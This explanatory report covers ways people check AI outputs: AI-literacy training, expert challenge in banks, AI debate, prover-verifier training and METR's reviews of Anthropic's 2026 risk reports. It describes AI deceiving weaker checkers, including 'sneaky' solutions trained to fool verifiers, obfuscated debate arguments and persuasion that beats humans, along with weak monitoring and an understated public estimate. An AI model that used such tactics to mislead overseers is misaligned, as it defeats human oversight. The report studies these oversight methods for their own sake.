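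Being able to predict a model's outputs may not be enough for readers to catch its wrong answers, because they also need knowledge of the case. A loan officer might predict perfectly that a model will refuse anyone with less than a year in their job, and still not know which of those people would repay. Practicing prediction could help an officer who has that knowledge notice a bad rule. Readers who lack it would probably just lose confidence in everything the model produces.

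A prediction test may work better as an entry requirement. A bank could require staff to predict a model's behaviour accurately on unfamiliar cases before they explain its decisions to customers. This would at least keep staff with a false picture of the model from passing that picture on, but the bank would have to prepare new cases and give feedback each time the model changes.

### Training people in AI and its limits

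Training is an appealing safeguard because one course can help with many later decisions. The most widely reported result comes from Pakistan, where 58 physicians completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that those who then used GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who used conventional online resources.

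KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement for a talk, credits the AI training with this improvement. But both groups had the training, so the difference between them shows the benefit of having GPT-4o. We can't tell from the experiment how untrained physicians would have done with it.

In a second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians with 20 hours of training received AI advice either with or without errors, according to the abstract. KAUST reports that confident but wrong diagnoses lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, but its announcement describes the comparison group as working without AI. Under either description, bad advice made trained physicians less accurate. Like the first trial, this one had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

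Much shorter warnings can change how people respond to AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combines two experiments in which 3,208 people discussed politics with a chatbot. Brief warnings reduced the chatbot's effect on their attitudes and beliefs by 48%. Their overall trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, a change that was not statistically significant.

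The warnings therefore had a more specific effect than lowering trust in AI generally, but the result doesn't show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Someone who resists every argument also halves the influence of true ones, and a person who knows little about a policy may have no other way to resist.

Clearer evidence of discrimination comes from *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), which taught analysts to recognise images made by AI. It separates two things that training could change. One is how well people tell AI images from real ones, and the other is how readily they call any image AI-made. The usual measure of the former is

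*d′* = *z*(AI images labelled AI) − *z*(real images labelled AI)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. If people just became more suspicious, both proportions would rise and *d′* could stay the same. After the training, *d′* rose by 0.36, a significant improvement, while the small shift towards suspicion was not significant. As an illustration, an analyst who had labelled 69% of AI images and 31% of real ones as AI would move to about 75% and 25%.

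The analysts had learned what to look for from examples of five types of visual flaw. In terms of the inequality, this training raised the catch rate. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes cannot do that for someone who wouldn't recognise a mistake. But this kind of training covers only the errors its designers already know, and people may need new training when image generators stop producing the same flaws.

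## Independent challenge by someone who can check

Training improves a reader's own ability to catch mistakes, but nobody can learn dermatology or credit modelling for the sake of one decision. A reader without the knowledge can ask someone who has it, and then she has to decide whether to believe that person. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other when she can't judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

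- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified people think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### What remains when the expert is an AI system

A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something by watching two experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence of expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too. They are hardly evidence when they come from a language model, which writes fluently whether it is right or wrong.

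Agreement among experts helps only if they might have disagreed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to his word. The arithmetic is short. Suppose a reader thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and then X, who is right 80% of the time, endorses it. The odds that it is right become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If Y endorses it as well, she should multiply those odds by

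P(Y agrees, given that X endorses it and it is right) / P(Y agrees, given that X endorses it and it is wrong)

If Y works independently and is also right 80% of the time, this ratio is 4. The odds that X is right rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If Y agrees with X 90% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

Language models learn from largely the same text, so their answers are less independent than their different brand names suggest. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Asking a second chatbot is still useful, but less useful than asking a second, independent expert.

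A model has no financial interests of its own, but the company selling it does, so evidence about such interests still matters. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001, only someone with astronomical knowledge could work out whether people in Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. A novice who has repeatedly seen an expert's predictions come true has good reason to trust the next one without understanding how the expert makes them.

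People can judge some AI outputs by their track record. A lender can see which borrowers repaid, and a biopsy can settle whether a mole was a melanoma. But a track record covers only one model doing one kind of task, and companies often replace their models. Explanations are even harder to judge this way, because no later event reveals why the model refused an applicant.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues against pursuing Goldman's question, because novices who try to choose between disagreeing experts won't reliably end up with better-justified beliefs. That is a reason to have people with relevant expertise do the checking, as banks do with their models.

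### Effective challenge in banks

In 2011 US bank regulators asked banks for "effective challenge" of their models in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, replaced SR 11-7 but kept the idea. Effective challenge means critical analysis of a model, from development through everyday use, by experts who understand it, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

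Without that standing, a reviewer can only offer an opinion. The guidance doesn't require that reviewers have a veto, but those who can't delay or stop a model have little leverage when its developers disagree. A reviewer with all three could have dealt with the spike in income at age 38 by asking for the data behind the chart, finding the filled-in ages, and holding the model back until somebody fixed them.

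The 2026 guidance is weaker than it may sound. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast, so a bank that has a language model write the reasons for its loan decisions must work out its own controls. The guidance also says that, for some models, "interpretability measures" may be more practical than examining the theory behind the design. A reviewer who uses them could rely on the same kind of SHAP chart that misled the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study.

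There is little evidence on how well effective challenge works. Nobody seems to have compared banks that practise it with similar banks that don't, and successes are hard to see because a model that a reviewer stopped never causes a loss. Failures are easier to find. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan's review group approved a new model for estimating how much the bank's chief investment office could lose on its trades. The office lost about $6 billion that year. Staff ran the model on spreadsheets, partly by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as intended, which made the risk look smaller.

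The spreadsheet error didn't cause the loss by itself, but reviewers are there to catch such errors. JPMorgan had competent reviewers in a separate group, so on paper it met the conditions. But the bank's own 2013 report found some evidence that the group had hurried because of pressure from the office, and that this may have made it more willing to overlook flaws. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a formally separate review group may not stay independent when a trading desk presses it to hurry.

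### Debate before a judge who knows less

Human reviewers are scarce, and some AI systems now work on problems that few people understand. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having AI systems challenge each other. In a typical version:

1. Two copies of a model get the same question and argue for different answers.
2. Each writes an opening argument.
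3. Over several rounds, each reads the other's argument, attacks it and defends its own.
4. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and picks an answer.
5. If developers use debate for training, the model that convinced the judge gets the reward.

Debate is meant to let the judge reach a verdict without following the whole argument. If one debater makes a false claim, the other has a reason to point it out, and the judge only has to decide whether that claim is true.

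In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about short stories. Debaters who had read the story argued before a judge who had not. They could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the answers. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

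These judges lacked only information. Anyone who had read the story could have answered, and the genuine quotations gave the judges parts of it. But someone who can't do physics may not understand the evidence even when she has all of it.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked at this difference later in 2024, using weaker language models as judges. Their tasks included mathematics, coding and logic as well as questions about texts. On every kind of task, debate beat "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text the judge hadn't seen. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

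Two studies from 2025 had different results. Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19, after reading either a debate between AIs or the case made by a single AI adviser. Debate made judges more accurate, by up to 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views and up to 5 among sceptics. Because these judges already had opinions, the result is more useful for public disputes than the one with the short stories.

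Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between an AI system and its overseer grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. When the AI system was 400 points stronger than its overseer, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time with debate and at most 14% of the time in the three other games they tried.

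### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Debate takes a second system and several rounds of argument. It would be simpler if a model wrote its answers so that a reader could check them in the first place. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for this in 2024, using school mathematics problems. They repeated the following cycle:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a written solution is correct.
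2. A larger model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. It also learns, in a separate "sneaky" role, to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones.

Without the sneaky role, the large model could learn whatever tricks work on the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool during training. People checking solutions under time pressure also became more accurate when the solutions came from the helpful role, although nobody had trained the model on human judgements of clarity. Training only for correct answers made solutions harder to follow.

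The model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained just to get the right answer. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on. The process produces both an honest model that is easy to check and a dishonest one that is good at fooling people, so the method depends on the developer releasing the honest one.

School mathematics is a convenient subject because every problem has a known answer to train against. If a model writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, a small program can check every step, not just the answer, and how persuasively the model writes makes no difference. The reader still has to make sure that the proved statement is the one they care about. No comparable check exists for a claim such as "she is likely to default".

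### Does the judge reward truth or persuasion?

The main objection is that a judge who can't check the subject will reward whichever argument is more convincing, so training a model to win over such a judge might teach it to persuade. This objection has become more serious as models have improved. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

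Supporters of debate reply that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent is attacking it. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue about texts that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from one consultant, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When the researchers compared humans with less skilled AIs, they found that judges were more accurate with more skilled debaters but less accurate with more skilled consultants. Khan and colleagues also found that making debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth.

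So persuasive skill seems to do harm when only one side has it and good when both do. This fits the experiments on exam problems, where readers chose better when they saw the case against an answer as well as the case for it. But these experiments used questions where an opponent could point to a sentence in the text, and their debaters were much less persuasive than the best persuaders of 2026. The pattern may not hold for a champion-beating model arguing about something the judge can't look up.

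A dishonest debater can also survive questioning by using what Beth Barnes and Christiano in 2020 called an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which some step must be wrong but neither side can find out which. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, which looks to the judge like a weak objection to a detailed case. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain mathematical assumptions, but their proof doesn't show that real arguments meet those assumptions.

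Copies of one model may also share a blind spot. If both debaters believe the same false premise, neither will attack it, and the judge will never hear it questioned.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, an outside reviewer examined the explanation in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, of why the company thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. If something did go wrong, it argues, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

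Anthropic published a redacted version and gave the evaluation group METR the internal one. The section also includes a review by Claude, but Claude is the model family being assessed, so its review is not really an independent opinion in Goldman's sense.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker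 than the public evidence suggested.

Readers of the public version could see that Anthropic had removed passages, but not whether the removed passages counted for or against the monitoring. They might have contained commercial secrets with no bearing on safety, or extra evidence that the monitoring worked. Readers also had little reason to suspect that the disclosures gave too favourable a picture, because some of them were unflattering. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists one such disclosure, about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Even now, readers know only that the missing examples made an expert think worse of the monitoring, and they cannot check that judgement themselves.

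Both sides concluded that the risk is low, but their reasons affect whether that conclusion will hold for later models. If good safeguards keep the risk low, they may also work for the next model, but if the risk is low only because current models aren't capable enough, the conclusion won't hold once a more capable one arrives. A reader who knew only that METR agreed would miss this difference.

METR had found something similar in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had argued there that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and thought the survey was too small and crude to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but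 would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. A lay reader could not have caught the miscounted answer, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review.

Both the public and private wording are known for another part of the August report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Less than 2" and "about 2" both accurately describe 1.97, but they give a reader rather different ideas of how close the company was to a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's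 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How independent is METR?

By the banks' standard, METR has the expertise, but its independence is less clear and it has no power to stop a model. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have removed any part of their text or blocked publication. They state that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

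METR had far more access for a second project, which ran from August to October 2026. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers. That may well be true, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

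Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, the group is small, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever access it grants. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment for the assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR, unlike a bank examiner, had to accept this.

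Gyges is right about authority, but METR's reviews still have some value. By Goldman's test, a reviewer's agreement is evidence only if the reviewer would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false, so a reviewer who endorsed everything would fail. METR has told readers that the evidence in one report was inadequate, that the monitoring described in another was weaker than it looked, and that a threshold may already have been crossed. Because METR has disagreed in these cases, its agreement that the risk is low counts as some evidence that it is. It is hard to say how much, since METR itself notes that criticising a company's redactions could lose it future access.
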